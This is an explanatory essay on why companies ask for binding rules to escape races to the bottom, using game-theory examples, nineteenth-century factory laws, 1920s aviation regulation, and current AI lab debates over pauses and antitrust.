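# When companies ask for binding rules to escape a race to the bottom

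## Why a company might ask to be regulated

Companies often lobby against new rules for their own industry, but sometimes they lobby for them. They commonly say that they would accept a stricter standard if their rivals had to meet it too, but that a firm acting alone would lose business to those that don't. Similar arguments came up over ozone-depleting chemicals, bank capital and car safety, and heads of AI companies make them today. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, warned that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and so make the risks of AI more acute. His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), sets out principles for AI legislation alongside steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily.

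In a race to the bottom, each firm lowers a standard because its rivals do or might, and all of them end up with a standard they would jointly reject. The image comes from American company law. In a 1933 Supreme Court dissent about a Florida tax on chain stores, Justice Louis Brandeis described states that competed for company registrations by offering ever laxer rules.

Firms in a race to the bottom face a collective-action problem. They would all be better off if every firm acted with restraint, but each gains by defecting, so none holds back. The philosopher Amanda Askell and colleagues describe the race to the bottom on AI safety in these terms, in a passage quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026).

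The usual remedy is a binding rule, a legal requirement that a government enforces by detecting and penalising violations. Pledges and voluntary codes lack this enforcement, even when an outsider checks them. Amodei likened outside monitoring of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to bank supervision. The media scholar David Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank regulators have an effect only because the government backs them with serious penalties.

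### Two firms and one safeguard

In a simple example, two firms, A and B, each earn 10, and a safeguard costs 2. A firm that omits the safeguard can charge less, and takes 3 in sales from a rival that has it. Each omission also reduces both firms' earnings by 2 through lost public trust, because customers who hear of an accident often cannot tell which firm is careful.

| | B adopts | B omits |
|---|---|---|
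| A adopts | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 3, B earns 11 |
| A omits | A earns 11, B earns 3 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

Each firm starts with 10. If only one omits the safeguard, it gains 3 in sales and loses 2 in trust, ending with 11. Its rival pays 2 for the safeguard and loses 3 in sales and 2 in trust, ending with 3. If both omit it, each firm loses 2 in trust for each omission, ending with 6.

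If B adopts the safeguard, A earns 11 by omitting it and 8 by adopting it. If B omits it, A earns 6 by omitting it and 3 by adopting it. Whatever A expects B to do, A earns 3 more by omitting the safeguard, and the same is true for B. Both therefore omit it and earn 6 each, although they would each earn 8 if both adopted it. This can happen even if nobody is greedy or mistaken about the danger, because a manager who sincerely prefers the safeguard faces the same payoffs.

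A binding rule changes these payoffs. Omission earns a firm 3 more than adoption whatever its rival does, so an expected penalty above 3 makes adoption the better choice. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that inspectors catch the violation. The fine must therefore exceed 6 if they catch half of all violations, and 30 if they catch one in ten. Both firms then adopt, earn 8 each and pay no fine. Because each earns 6 without the rule, each would still gain if it contributed less than 2 to the cost of inspection. A penalty too small to change their choices leaves the firms worse off than no penalty. With an expected penalty of 1, both still omit and earn 5 each.

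The trap exists only if a firm that omits the safeguard loses between 1 and 5 in trust. Omitting it saves the firm 2 and adds 3 in sales, a gain of 5 before subtracting the firm's own loss of trust. If that loss were above 5, each firm would adopt the safeguard without being required to. If it were below 1, the two firms would earn more if neither had the safeguard than if both did.

In a version with no loss of trust, a firm that omits alone earns 13 and its rival earns 5. If both omit, each earns 10, and if both adopt, each earns 8. The firms still omit, but now both earn more than if they had both adopted, so they have no joint reason to ask for a rule. This is true however much outsiders suffer. If every omission poisoned a river and cost the people downstream 100, the firms' own earnings would not change. The public may need a rule more in this version than in the first, but the industry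 would have good reason to fight it.

Harm to the public traps firms only if it also hurts them, through lost customers, lawsuits, departing staff or the prospect of harsher law. A company that says competition forces it to cut corners is therefore claiming that when it and its rivals all do so, they all earn less and the public is less safe.

### Rules that constrain and rules that serve the industry

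Firms can also ask for a rule and get one that changes nothing. A rule is a real constraint if it makes the firms that asked for it do something costly they would not otherwise have done, and if it serves its stated purpose. In the first version of the example, a rule with an expected penalty above 3 meets both conditions. A rule with an expected penalty of 1 fails, and so does one that requires a safeguard both firms already have. A rule can also be expensive without serving its purpose, for instance if it requires paperwork that makes no product safer.

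Critics often suspect regulatory capture when companies ask for rules, and Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has faced this charge for advocating regulation. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture strictly, as an industry steering regulation, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards its own. An industry can therefore profit from a rule without having captured the regulation. Both firms in the example gain 2 from an effective rule, but the people whom the safeguard protects presumably gain too.

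Carpenter and Moss argue that establishing capture requires an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn, a shift in policy away from that interest, and deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. They accept that this standard may lead them to miss some cases, but think careless diagnosis is the more common mistake. They call capture weak when the industry has reduced a regulation's benefits but the public is still better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would be better off scrapping the regulation or replacing it entirely. A company's request for a rule cannot establish either kind, because capture depends on what happens to the policy.

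### Why firms do not settle it among themselves

If each firm loses 2 when both omit the safeguard, they could promise each other to adopt it. But the promise alone doesn't change the payoffs. Each firm still gains 3 by breaking it, and does best when it breaks the promise and the other keeps it. A firm that does this is free riding, because it benefits from the public trust that its rival's restraint protects without adopting the safeguard itself. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that the problem gets worse as a group gets larger.

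Two firms that face the same choice every year can partly escape the race to the bottom through a private pact to keep the safeguard. If A omits the safeguard and B responds by omitting it from then on, A gains 3 in the first year and loses 2 in each later year, compared with keeping the pact, so two years of retaliation more than cancel the gain. But B can retaliate only if it detects the omission, and A gains another 3 every year the omission stays hidden. Private pacts therefore depend on verification, which is hard when the safeguard is deep inside a factory or a computer system.

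Voluntary pacts also depend on no new firm entering the market. Suppose A and B keep their word, but a third firm enters without the safeguard. If A and B each lose 3 in sales to it and 2 from reduced trust, each firm's payoff falls from 8 to 3. The new firm isn't bound by the pact, which has made its entry more profitable.

Calls for a pause in AI development have run into the same difficulties. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked all AI labs to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. Felstead argues that this was because no lab could be confident the others would follow. That is plausible, but the labs would also have kept training if they simply preferred to, like the firms in the version without a loss of trust.

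Anthropic has since been more explicit about when it would slow down. In a 2026 essay that Felstead discusses, the company's research institute wrote that it expected Anthropic would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. It argued that a pause by one company would only change who leads. It also said that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

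Even if firms solved all of this, their pact could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harms. But they treat a narrow group, ordinarily including agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, without examining the justification.

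The two-firm table helps explain the suspicion, because it describes a would-be cartel if "safeguard" is replaced with "high price". Each firm gains by undercutting the other, but both would be better off if neither did. Customers benefit when firms undercut each other, and antitrust law exists to stop firms from agreeing not to. Courts have been unwilling to make an exception for safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

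The legal risk grows with the strength of the commitment. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer whose AI model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models. Felstead compares several versions. If each lab decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are riskier, though defensible. A formal pact between the labs risks being ruled illegal *per se*. The features that would make a pause hold, such as notification, verification and consequences for defection, also prove that an agreement exists. A pact loose enough to be safe in court would therefore probably leave labs with about as much to gain from defecting as before.

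The antitrust risk became real in September 2026, when four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports the plaintiffs' argument that a slowdown would reduce the value of paid AI subscriptions. Their case relies almost entirely on public statements by executives, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). One is Amodei's remark that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, which the plaintiffs offer as evidence that the companies understood the risk. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

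Lawyers disagree about how much collaboration antitrust law prevents. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that collaboration between competitors is not always anticompetitive, and Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than talk of a waiver suggests. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption for rivals who slow down together, and one recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Many of the experts wanted guidance from the enforcement agencies, but little is available. Schnabel and Crane wrote in Just Security in August 2026 that the agencies' old guidelines on collaboration no longer offer reassurance and that a formal opinion often takes months.

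A statute would remove most of the antitrust difficulty, because firms that obey a legal mandate are not conspiring. Felstead thinks this is the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Rivals may also campaign together for such a statute, because the Supreme Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that the Sherman Act does not apply to joint efforts to obtain legislation. Firms that cannot safely enforce an agreement among themselves can therefore still ask the government for an enforceable rule.

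### When the rule stops at the border

A national rule may not stop the race to the bottom when competitors are based abroad. If firm B is in another country and only A's government requires the safeguard, A adopts it and earns 3, while B omits it and earns 11. A would earn 6 without any rule, so it has reason to oppose a regulation it would have welcomed if B were in the same country.

The same table applies to the two governments as to the firms. If each government cares mainly about its own firm's earnings, each does better by leaving that firm unregulated. No authority above them can levy a fine. Amodei raises a version of this worry when he writes that declining to build AI may simply give it to authoritarian powers. Anthropic's conditions for a pause likewise include labs in several countries.

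A government can reduce the problem by regulating what firms sell in its market, wherever they make it. A foreign firm that wants those customers must then adopt the safeguard too. Large markets sometimes raise standards elsewhere. Other American states, for example, eventually adopted some of California's environmental rules. Regulating sales works less well when the foreign firm can prosper in other markets, and an accident abroad may still frighten customers at home.

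### Three views of the same request

Outsiders rarely know an industry's payoffs, so they can interpret the same request in opposite ways. In autumn 2026 AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together. Firms caught in a race to the bottom might well ask for that. But the Trump administration saw the request as an attempt to shut out competitors, according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

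There are three main explanations for why firms ask for binding rules. In the escape view, they are caught in a collective-action trap and want rules to get out of it. In the advantage view, they want rules that burden their rivals more than themselves. In the anticipation view, they expect rules anyway and ask in order to get weaker, later or more uniform ones.

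## The view that firms ask because they are trapped

On the escape view, firms that ask for a rule mostly mean what they say. The argument has four premises: the firms would all prefer a higher standard, none can keep to it alone, a private agreement would not hold, and a law that binds everyone removes the disadvantage of keeping to the standard. If all four are true, a firm has good reason to ask for a law even if it cares only about profit.

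The reasoning goes back at least to 1832, when the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued for collective measures against child labour. He wrote that in some cases everybody would gain if all followed a rule, but nobody gains by following it "unless he has some assurance that others will do so too". Ertürk (2019) quotes the passage in *Class Agency under Conditions of Self-Enforcement*. Mill later argued that a law can give effect to people's judgement of their own interests instead of overruling it. In *Factory reform* (2011), the history blogger richardjohnbr illustrates this with employers who want a ten-hour day but whose rivals resist it.

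The economist Thomas Schelling found a similar problem in ice hockey. His *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* begins with Teddy Green, a Boston player who had suffered a severe head injury from an opponent's stick. *Newsweek* reported in 1969 that players still would not choose individually to wear helmets. Some were vain, some feared ridicule, and many believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. Yet in secret ballots players almost always favour a rule that requires helmets, according to an article about Schelling in the Taipei Times (2005). The ballots help distinguish players who dislike helmets from those who would wear them if their opponents did, since both groups play without helmets when there is no rule.

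Schelling extended the analysis to groups of any size. Suppose ten firms employ children from the same towns. A firm that shortens their hours loses 5, but the children grow up healthier, which is worth 1 to each of the ten firms that may later hire them. A firm that shortens hours alone loses 4 overall. If all ten do so, each loses 5 and gains 10, so each is 5 better off.

A partial agreement can also work if enough firms join. With six members, each gains 6 and pays 5, so it is 1 better off than if nobody acted. With five members, each only breaks even. Schelling called the size of the smallest group that can gain in this way *k*, which is six here. But a group of six is fragile, because the four firms outside it gain 6 each at no cost, and a member that leaves gains 5 instead of 1.

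A law that binds all ten firms solves this problem, but somebody has to campaign for it. Mancur Olson pointed out that lobbying is itself a collective-action problem, because a firm benefits from a favourable law whether or not it helped to obtain it. In the example, the law is worth 5 to each firm and 50 to all ten together. If the campaign costs 20, no firm will pay for it alone. Olson expected such groups to act only if they were small, if one member gained enough to bear the whole cost, or if contributors received some separate reward. A firm that gained 25 from the law would fund the campaign by itself. Large firms may therefore lead a campaign even when small firms want the law just as much.

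The law must also be enforced. In *Capital Volume One*, Karl Marx notes that the British Parliament passed five labour laws between 1802 and 1833 but voted no money to enforce them, and mills kept working children through the night. The Factory Act of 1833 created an inspectorate, but according to UK Parliament's history of the Act, there were only four inspectors for 4,000 mills and evasion was widespread.

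Ertürk uses a simple model to explain how firms could still come to comply with such a law. An expected penalty can make compliance the better choice for a firm once enough others comply, and a larger penalty reduces how many others are needed. He suggests that organised workers supplied some of the pressure that the state could not.

### The Staffordshire potters

In the early 1860s the Staffordshire potteries employed about 4,500 children under thirteen and 6,500 young people between thirteen and eighteen. Many of the children turned wheels or carried moulded clay into stoves at 120 to 130 degrees Fahrenheit. They generally worked 11 or 12 hours a day under the best masters, and sometimes 13 or 14 under the worst. H. A. Bruce gave these details when he presented the government's bill to the House of Commons in 1864 (UK Parliament, *Bill 55 second reading*).

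The pottery manufacturers had asked for legislation themselves. According to Marx, 26 firms with extensive potteries, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned for it at the beginning of 1863. They wrote that work at such a young age stunted children's growth and left them ignorant. They deplored these evils but could not prevent them "by any scheme of agreement between the manufacturers", because only some employers would consent. Bruce thought this was perhaps the first time employers had begun a campaign to protect workers from excessive hours.

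The escape view requires that the long hours hurt the masters as well as the children, and some evidence suggests they did. Bruce reported that many of the more respectable potters kept their own children out of the most dangerous and tiring work, so the masters had to recruit from poorer families and from around the collieries. Among men aged 45 to 55 in Stoke-upon-Trent, chest diseases killed 1,309 per 100,000, compared with 692 in England and Wales. Some other medical evidence was weaker. J. T. Arlidge, a local physician, had written that at least two-thirds of the potters suffered from scrofula, a disease of the glands and bones, but he later reduced this to about a third, explaining that he had mainly observed infirmary patients.

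Besides competition, the masters had difficulty with their workmen's habits. Many adult potters hired the boys themselves, idled early in the week and then worked very long days to make up the time. The masters admitted that they could not stop this without risking unrest. They therefore had a motive for wanting a law that was separate from escaping a race to the bottom, since it would have let them impose a change on their workmen that they were afraid to impose themselves.

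They also wanted a particular kind of law. According to Viscount Ingestre, a Staffordshire MP, the petition asked Parliament to ban children under ten from the potteries. William Copeland, an MP and pottery manufacturer, proposed a limit of seven and a half hours a day for children above that age. The masters did not want the Factory Acts, which allowed children to start at eight but required schooling. Those Acts also limited children under thirteen to six and a half hours of work a day, according to the list on The Peel Web. Many masters preferred the rules for mines, which permitted full-time work from the age of ten. Bruce replied with reports from school inspectors, one of whom called the education clauses of the mines law "a complete failure" in his district.

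Parliament extended the Factory Acts to the potteries and five other trades in 1864. The potters got shorter hours for children than Copeland had proposed, a schooling requirement they had resisted, and a lower starting age than they wanted. The bill eased the change by letting twelve-year-olds work the longer hours of young persons for the first thirty months. The law was still a real constraint on paper, because a master who had worked ten-year-olds for 11 hours now had to reorganise the work, but enforcement was weaker in practice. According to richardjohnbr, the factory inspectorate had about twenty staff for some thirty years after 1839. It won more than three-quarters of its prosecutions, partly because it brought only strong cases.

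Marx adds the example of cotton manufacturers in Blackburn, who agreed in 1871 to shorten working hours for a fixed period. The wealthier ones, which combined spinning with weaving, used the fall in output to expand at the expense of small employers. The small employers then urged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised them money for it. Their motive was presumably self-interest rather than concern for the workers, since a limit on everyone now suited them better than an agreement their larger rivals could exploit.

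### The airlines and the Air Commerce Act

American aviation companies of the 1920s had a more commercial reason to want a common standard. Neither pilots nor aircraft needed a federal licence, and many people feared chaos as traffic grew. *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation*, a history by today's US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), records that businesses with an interest in air transport pushed the government for safety standards. According to another FAA history, industry leaders believed the aeroplane could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action. Kennedy writes for History.com that they wanted safety rules partly to attract passengers. A careful airline could train its own pilots, but it could do little about the fear that other people's crashes caused. This resembles the shared loss of trust in the two-firm example.

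President Calvin Coolidge appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow to advise on aviation. Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)* lists the board's recommendations, which included federal inspection of aircraft, licences for pilots and navigation aids. The Air Commerce Act, which Coolidge signed on 20 May 1926, covered all three. It instructed the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, to certify the airworthiness of aircraft and their major components, and to investigate accidents. A new Aeronautics Branch in the Department of Commerce carried out these duties.

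The Act also gave the industry things it would have wanted even without a race to the bottom. The government was to mark out airways, maintain navigation aids and arrange research, all of which made flying cheaper or easier for the companies. A firm might accept licensing in exchange for this help. The rules may also have been a small burden for established airlines, if they already hired competent pilots and maintained their aircraft. Untrained pilots with worn-out aeroplanes had more to lose. The case therefore supports the claim that firms can share an interest in safety rules, but it is weaker evidence that the rules changed how the firms that asked for them behaved.

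Accident figures cannot easily show how much the licensing rules helped. Federal investigation of accidents began with the Act, so there is no equally good record from before it. Flying also expanded quickly after 1926, so the number of crashes could have risen even as each flight became safer. Even a fall in crashes per mile would not isolate the effect of licences and inspections, because better aircraft and new navigation aids arrived in the same years.

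### Why not act alone?

The obvious objection to a firm that says it wants a higher standard is that nothing prevents it from adopting the standard now. Wedgwood could have stopped employing young children without waiting for Parliament. AI companies hear the same objection today.

The strength of the objection depends partly on what restraint costs. In the ten-firm example, a firm loses 4 by shortening hours alone. If shorter hours cost it only half a unit, it would gain by shortening them alone, and its request for a law would be hard to explain as an attempt to escape a trap. A company that omits cheap safeguards while asking for a law to require expensive ones therefore undermines its own argument.

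The effect of one firm's restraint also depends on whether rivals do what it refuses to do. If one pottery turns away eight-year-olds and the pottery next door hires them, the first has lost workers and no child is better off. If the careful firm fails, its customers go to less careful ones. But rivals cannot undo every kind of restraint. A factory that ventilates its workshops protects the people inside them whatever its competitors do.

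The potters could have done somewhat more than their petition implied. The best masters already kept children for two hours less than the worst, and they were still in business. Bruce also told the Commons that manufacturers in Glasgow and Newcastle had replaced some of the children's work with machinery. A rich Staffordshire firm could presumably have bought the same machines, but it might have struggled to halve children's hours while competitors kept theirs for the full day. The potters could have been slow to use the freedom they had and still have been sincere about wanting the law.

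### Did the factory laws favour large mills?

A more damaging objection is that a law can raise every firm's costs and still help the larger ones, because they bear those costs more easily. In *Factory Regulation* (1977), Howard Marvel argued that large textile manufacturers, who had gained influence in Parliament through the electoral reform of 1832, supported the 1833 Factory Act to raise smaller mills' costs and reduce their output.

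The argument depends on how mills got their power, as Jane Takes on History's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor* (2020) explains. Large mills mostly ran on steam. Many small ones ran on water and stopped when a river flooded or ran low, so their owners wanted children to work long hours afterwards to make up the lost time. Water mills also relied more on children. *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980) cites district records from 1835 in which the share of child workers was 50% to 200% higher in water mills than in steam mills. At the low end of that range, children made up about 21% of workers in water mills and 14% in steam mills. Marvel also found that penalties under the Act fell disproportionately on small mills.

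Marvel was unsure whether large owners had influenced enforcement or small mills had simply broken the law more often. The second explanation is plausible. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, a history of the period, little mills and water mills were the worst "in every respect" around 1833. If so, even an unbiased inspector would have fined them more. The same book describes these mills as already dying out in competition with others, so their larger rivals had less need for a law to get rid of them. The Act was also a poor tool for that purpose, because it had only four inspectors for the whole country.

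Ertürk accepts that Marvel raises a valid issue but thinks he dismisses a problem that mill owners shared. Workers' health was a common resource for employers, and each could use it up while the others bore part of the loss. Ertürk agrees with Douglas Booth, who argued in 1978 that the Factory Acts solved this collective-action problem. Marx's account is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the Act was made for manufacturers. He describes them agitating against it so fiercely that in 1835 the government proposed to apply the strictest limits only to children under twelve, instead of under thirteen. But those protests could have come mainly from the owners who Marvel thought would lose from the Act.

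Both readings can be partly right. A law may protect all mills from a slow decline in their workforce and still cost a water mill more than a steam mill. The advantage does not always go to large firms, since in Blackburn the small employers wanted a legal limit. Marvel's evidence makes it unsafe to infer a trap from some manufacturers' support for a factory law, but it does not rule one out.

### What the escape view predicts

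If a trap explains a request, firms of different sizes should support it, because small firms also lose when rivals undercut them. Whether small firms oppose the rule is a better test of this than who petitions for it, since Olson's argument leads one to expect large firms at the front of a campaign. In the potteries the petitioners were large, but another MP, Henry Grenfell, told the Commons that manufacturers and workmen were unanimous in wanting to try the mines rules. His account is consistent with the petition's statement that many employers would refuse a private agreement, because a trapped firm would refuse an agreement that its rivals might break but still accept a law that they had to follow.

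If firms ask for rules because they are trapped, they should also accept inspection and penalties, because without them competitors could ignore the law and still undercut the careful firm. The potters' record is mixed. Charles Adderley, who represented many of them in Parliament, called the Factory Act "a protection of the good manufacturer against the bad". But he also wanted it to work with "as little espionage as possible", and many potters preferred the rules for mines, whose schooling requirements had proved easy to evade. The aviation companies accepted more oversight, since the 1926 Act required federal approval for both pilots and aircraft.

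Finally, the firms that ask should not seek an exemption for themselves. An exempt firm could keep undercutting the rest, which is what it claimed to need a law to stop. A delay for a whole trade is easier to reconcile with the escape view. Every pottery had the same thirty months to adjust to the new age limits, so none gained an advantage over another by waiting.

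## The view that firms ask in order to burden their rivals

On the advantage view, a firm asks for a rule because it expects the rule to hurt its competitors more than itself. Even a firm that is content with existing standards can profit from stricter ones that raise its own costs, if its rivals lose customers or have to raise their prices.

George Stigler gave this view its modern form in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He rejected the common belief that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. He allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, but thought them rare.

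Stigler argued that an industry may prefer rules to money because money attracts new firms. American limits on oil imports cost consumers about $5 billion a year, and half that amount in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. But refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with everyone who then built a refinery. Stigler therefore expected any industry with enough political power to try to control the entry of new firms. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938.

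Industries may also seek rules against substitutes for their products, and Stigler tested this idea using state limits on trucks. By the early 1930s trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways, and every state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Stigler found stricter limits where rail journeys were short and looser ones where farms had many trucks, as one would expect if railways and farmers both pressed for rules that suited them. But he also found looser limits on four-wheel trucks where the roads were better, which is what a government that cared only about its roads would have chosen too.

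Stigler drew on Mancur Olson to explain why industries win such contests. Producers are a small group with a lot at stake, so they organise more easily than consumers (ProMarket, 2021). Voters also cannot decide every rule by referendum and have to leave most decisions to representatives. Stigler thought an informed public vote would have rejected the oil import quotas.

Many people now associate Stigler's article with regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in it. One critic in ProMarket thinks Stigler overclaimed when he described what regulation does "as a rule". Stigler's own evidence complicates the idea that rules favour large firms. The smallest refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the largest only 3.8%. Stigler explained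 that small firms have more influence in politics than in a market. An industry can therefore obtain protection from newcomers without its largest firms gaining an advantage over smaller ones.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

A firm that wants to burden its rivals needs a better public argument than its own profit. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains where it might find one. In 1976 Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a US government body, to review proposed regulations. He was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and that some feared his office would succeed in getting the rules dropped.

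Yandle compared firms that seek rules to burden their rivals to the bootleggers who support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Bootleggers sell alcohol illegally and do better when the legal sellers are shut. Baptists support the same laws because they disapprove of drinking. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle argued that such laws need both groups. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to act, and the bootleggers give them money. The Baptists also help monitor enforcement, which benefits the bootleggers.

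The two groups can still disagree about details. Baptists might support a ban on Sunday drinking, but bootleggers would not, because they would lose their customers. A company with a patent on a pollution filter has more reason to support a law that requires the filter than a pollution limit that lets each firm find the cheapest way to comply. Yandle's main example is the US Clean Air Act of 1977, which required new coal-fired power plants to install expensive scrubbers even if they burned clean coal. Producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states welcomed this, as did most environmental groups. Miners of cleaner western coal lost an advantage, and electricity customers paid more.

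A weakness of the theory is that almost every rule benefits somebody. A critic who looks for a bootlegger afterwards will usually find one, and Yandle wrote that they seem to be everywhere. In the early 1990s, courts and regulators closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers to protect the northern spotted owl. Timber prices soared, and the timber company Weyerhaeuser's first-quarter profit rose by 81% in a year. That windfall alone is no evidence that Weyerhaeuser wanted the restrictions. It is more telling that, according to a newspaper report Yandle cites, the company had hired biologists to look for owls outside its own timberland.

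A technological lead does not reliably make a company support regulation. *Environmental Lobbying, Innovation, and the Green Transition* (2026) reports that many green innovators engage in extensive "brown" lobbying. If firms generally lobbied for rules that gave them an advantage, one might expect those with cleaner technology to campaign for stricter environmental laws instead. Perhaps these innovators also own older plants that stricter laws would hurt.

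### When a cost is worth paying

Suppose a rule costs every firm in an industry a fixed 5 million a year, for example to run a testing laboratory. One large firm sells 1,000 million a year, and ten small firms each sell 20 million and earn a profit of 4 million. The rule would leave each small firm with a loss of 1 million, so all ten close. If the large firm takes over half of their 200 million in sales and earns a 10% margin on them, it gains 10 million, or 5 million after paying for its own laboratory.

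A rule that costs each firm 1% of its sales does not help a large firm take customers from its small rivals. A firm with sales of 1 billion pays 10 million, while a firm with sales of 20 million pays only 0.2 million and stays in business.

| Millions a year | Fixed cost of 5 | Cost of 1% of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Large firm pays | 5 | 10 |
| Each small firm would pay | 5 | 0.2 |
| Small firms that close | 10 | none |
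| Large firm's profit from new customers | 10 | 0 |
| Change in large firm's profit | +5 | −10 |

The large firm would therefore support the first rule and oppose the second, even if both protected the public equally well.

This works only if the fixed cost is between 4 million and 10 million. If it is lower, the small firms survive and the large firm pays the cost and gains nothing. If it is higher, the large firm spends more than it gains from the small firms' customers. Competition among large firms also reduces the benefit. Two equally large firms that shared the new sales would each gain 5 million and pay 5 million, so neither would have a reason to campaign. If the law exempted small firms, the large firm would bear the cost without gaining any sales.

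Together the ten small firms lose 40 million in profit, which is more than the large firm gains, so they could afford to spend far more on fighting the rule than the large firm could spend on promoting it. But no small firm would spend more than 4 million by itself, and the ten face the collective-action problem that Olson described, while the large firm can campaign alone.

A firm can gain from its rivals' higher costs even if the rivals stay in business. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman developed the idea of raising rivals' costs in the early 1980s, at first for tactics that don't involve the government. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984) then applied it to regulation in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* and found that a rule benefits a group of firms if it raises the market price by more than it raises those firms' average cost.

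For example, suppose a large firm can make a product for 6 and its small rivals can make it for 10. Competition among the small rivals keeps the price at 10, so the large firm earns 4 on each sale. A new rule adds 1 to the large firm's cost and 3 to its rivals' costs. If customers keep buying, the price rises to 13 and the large firm earns 6 on each sale. The small rivals pass their added cost on to customers and still break even, so they have little reason to fight the rule.

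This works only if customers cannot switch to a substitute. If they can buy one for 10, the price cannot rise, and the large firm earns 3 on each sale instead of 4. The rule must also cost the rivals more than it costs the large firm. If it adds 2 to everyone's costs, the price rises to 12 and the large firm still earns 4.

In some industries, a rule can even raise every firm's profits. If it adds to the cost of the units that are already the most expensive for each firm to produce, the price of everything they sell may go up, as it would under a cartel agreement.

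Salop and colleagues offered their analysis as a test of the advantage view. If a rule could not plausibly raise rivals' costs and bring its supporters extra profit, one can reject that motive for their support, though this would not prove that the rule was in the public interest. They also acknowledged that economists had little conclusive evidence that such motives alone explained environmental laws or food and drug safety rules.

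### Evidence from lobbying reports

*Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2026) examines over 20,000 US lobbying reports to find out which companies support stricter rules. Its theory works like the laboratory example. It predicts that large firms will support rules with high fixed costs, and that no firm will support rules that raise only the cost of each unit.

US law requires lobbyists to disclose the issues they work on, but their reports often leave out which side they are on. Searching the reports for words such as "support" is unreliable. In one report, a company supported a congressional resolution disapproving of an environmental rule, so it was probably against regulation. Other reports contain the word "opposition" only because it is in the title of a bill they list. Macedoni and Weinberger therefore classified a sample of reports by hand and used it to train a machine-learning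 algorithm, which classified the rest with 86–87% accuracy. They checked another sample by hand and found no systematic bias.

They then matched the companies' positions with their financial data. Among companies with the same amount of capital, those at the 75th percentile of sales were 12 percentage points more likely to support restrictive regulation than those at the 25th. The pattern was similar when they measured size by employment or market share. It was stronger in concentrated industries, such as tobacco and beverages, and in industries where most compliance costs are fixed, such as pharmaceuticals. Both results fit the theory, since a firm gains most from a rival's exit when few others compete for the customers.

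Companies with heavy debts or large investments in equipment that they could not easily put to other uses tended to oppose regulation. A chemical company may have to rebuild its plants to comply with a new rule, whereas a software company may only have to change its products.

Large companies might also support regulation to shape the rules, advertise the quality of their products, or improve their reputations. Macedoni and Weinberger tested these explanations by controlling for each company's lobbying expenditure, its research spending relative to its size, and its ratings for environmental and social conduct. Each measure was sometimes associated with support for regulation, but the relationship between size and support remained about as strong.

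The 12-point figure compares companies with different sales but equal capital. Companies with higher sales usually have more capital too, which makes them more likely to oppose regulation, so the difference between a typical large company and a typical small one may be much smaller. Macedoni and Weinberger's 2024 draft included estimates that did not hold capital constant, and in these a tenfold increase in sales raised the likelihood of support by only about 0.3 percentage points. The draft's algorithms also classified about 97% of the reports that took a side as supporting regulation, compared with 79% of those the economists had classified by hand. The economists later changed their methods, so the two versions are not directly comparable, but the size of the effect clearly depends on how one measures it.

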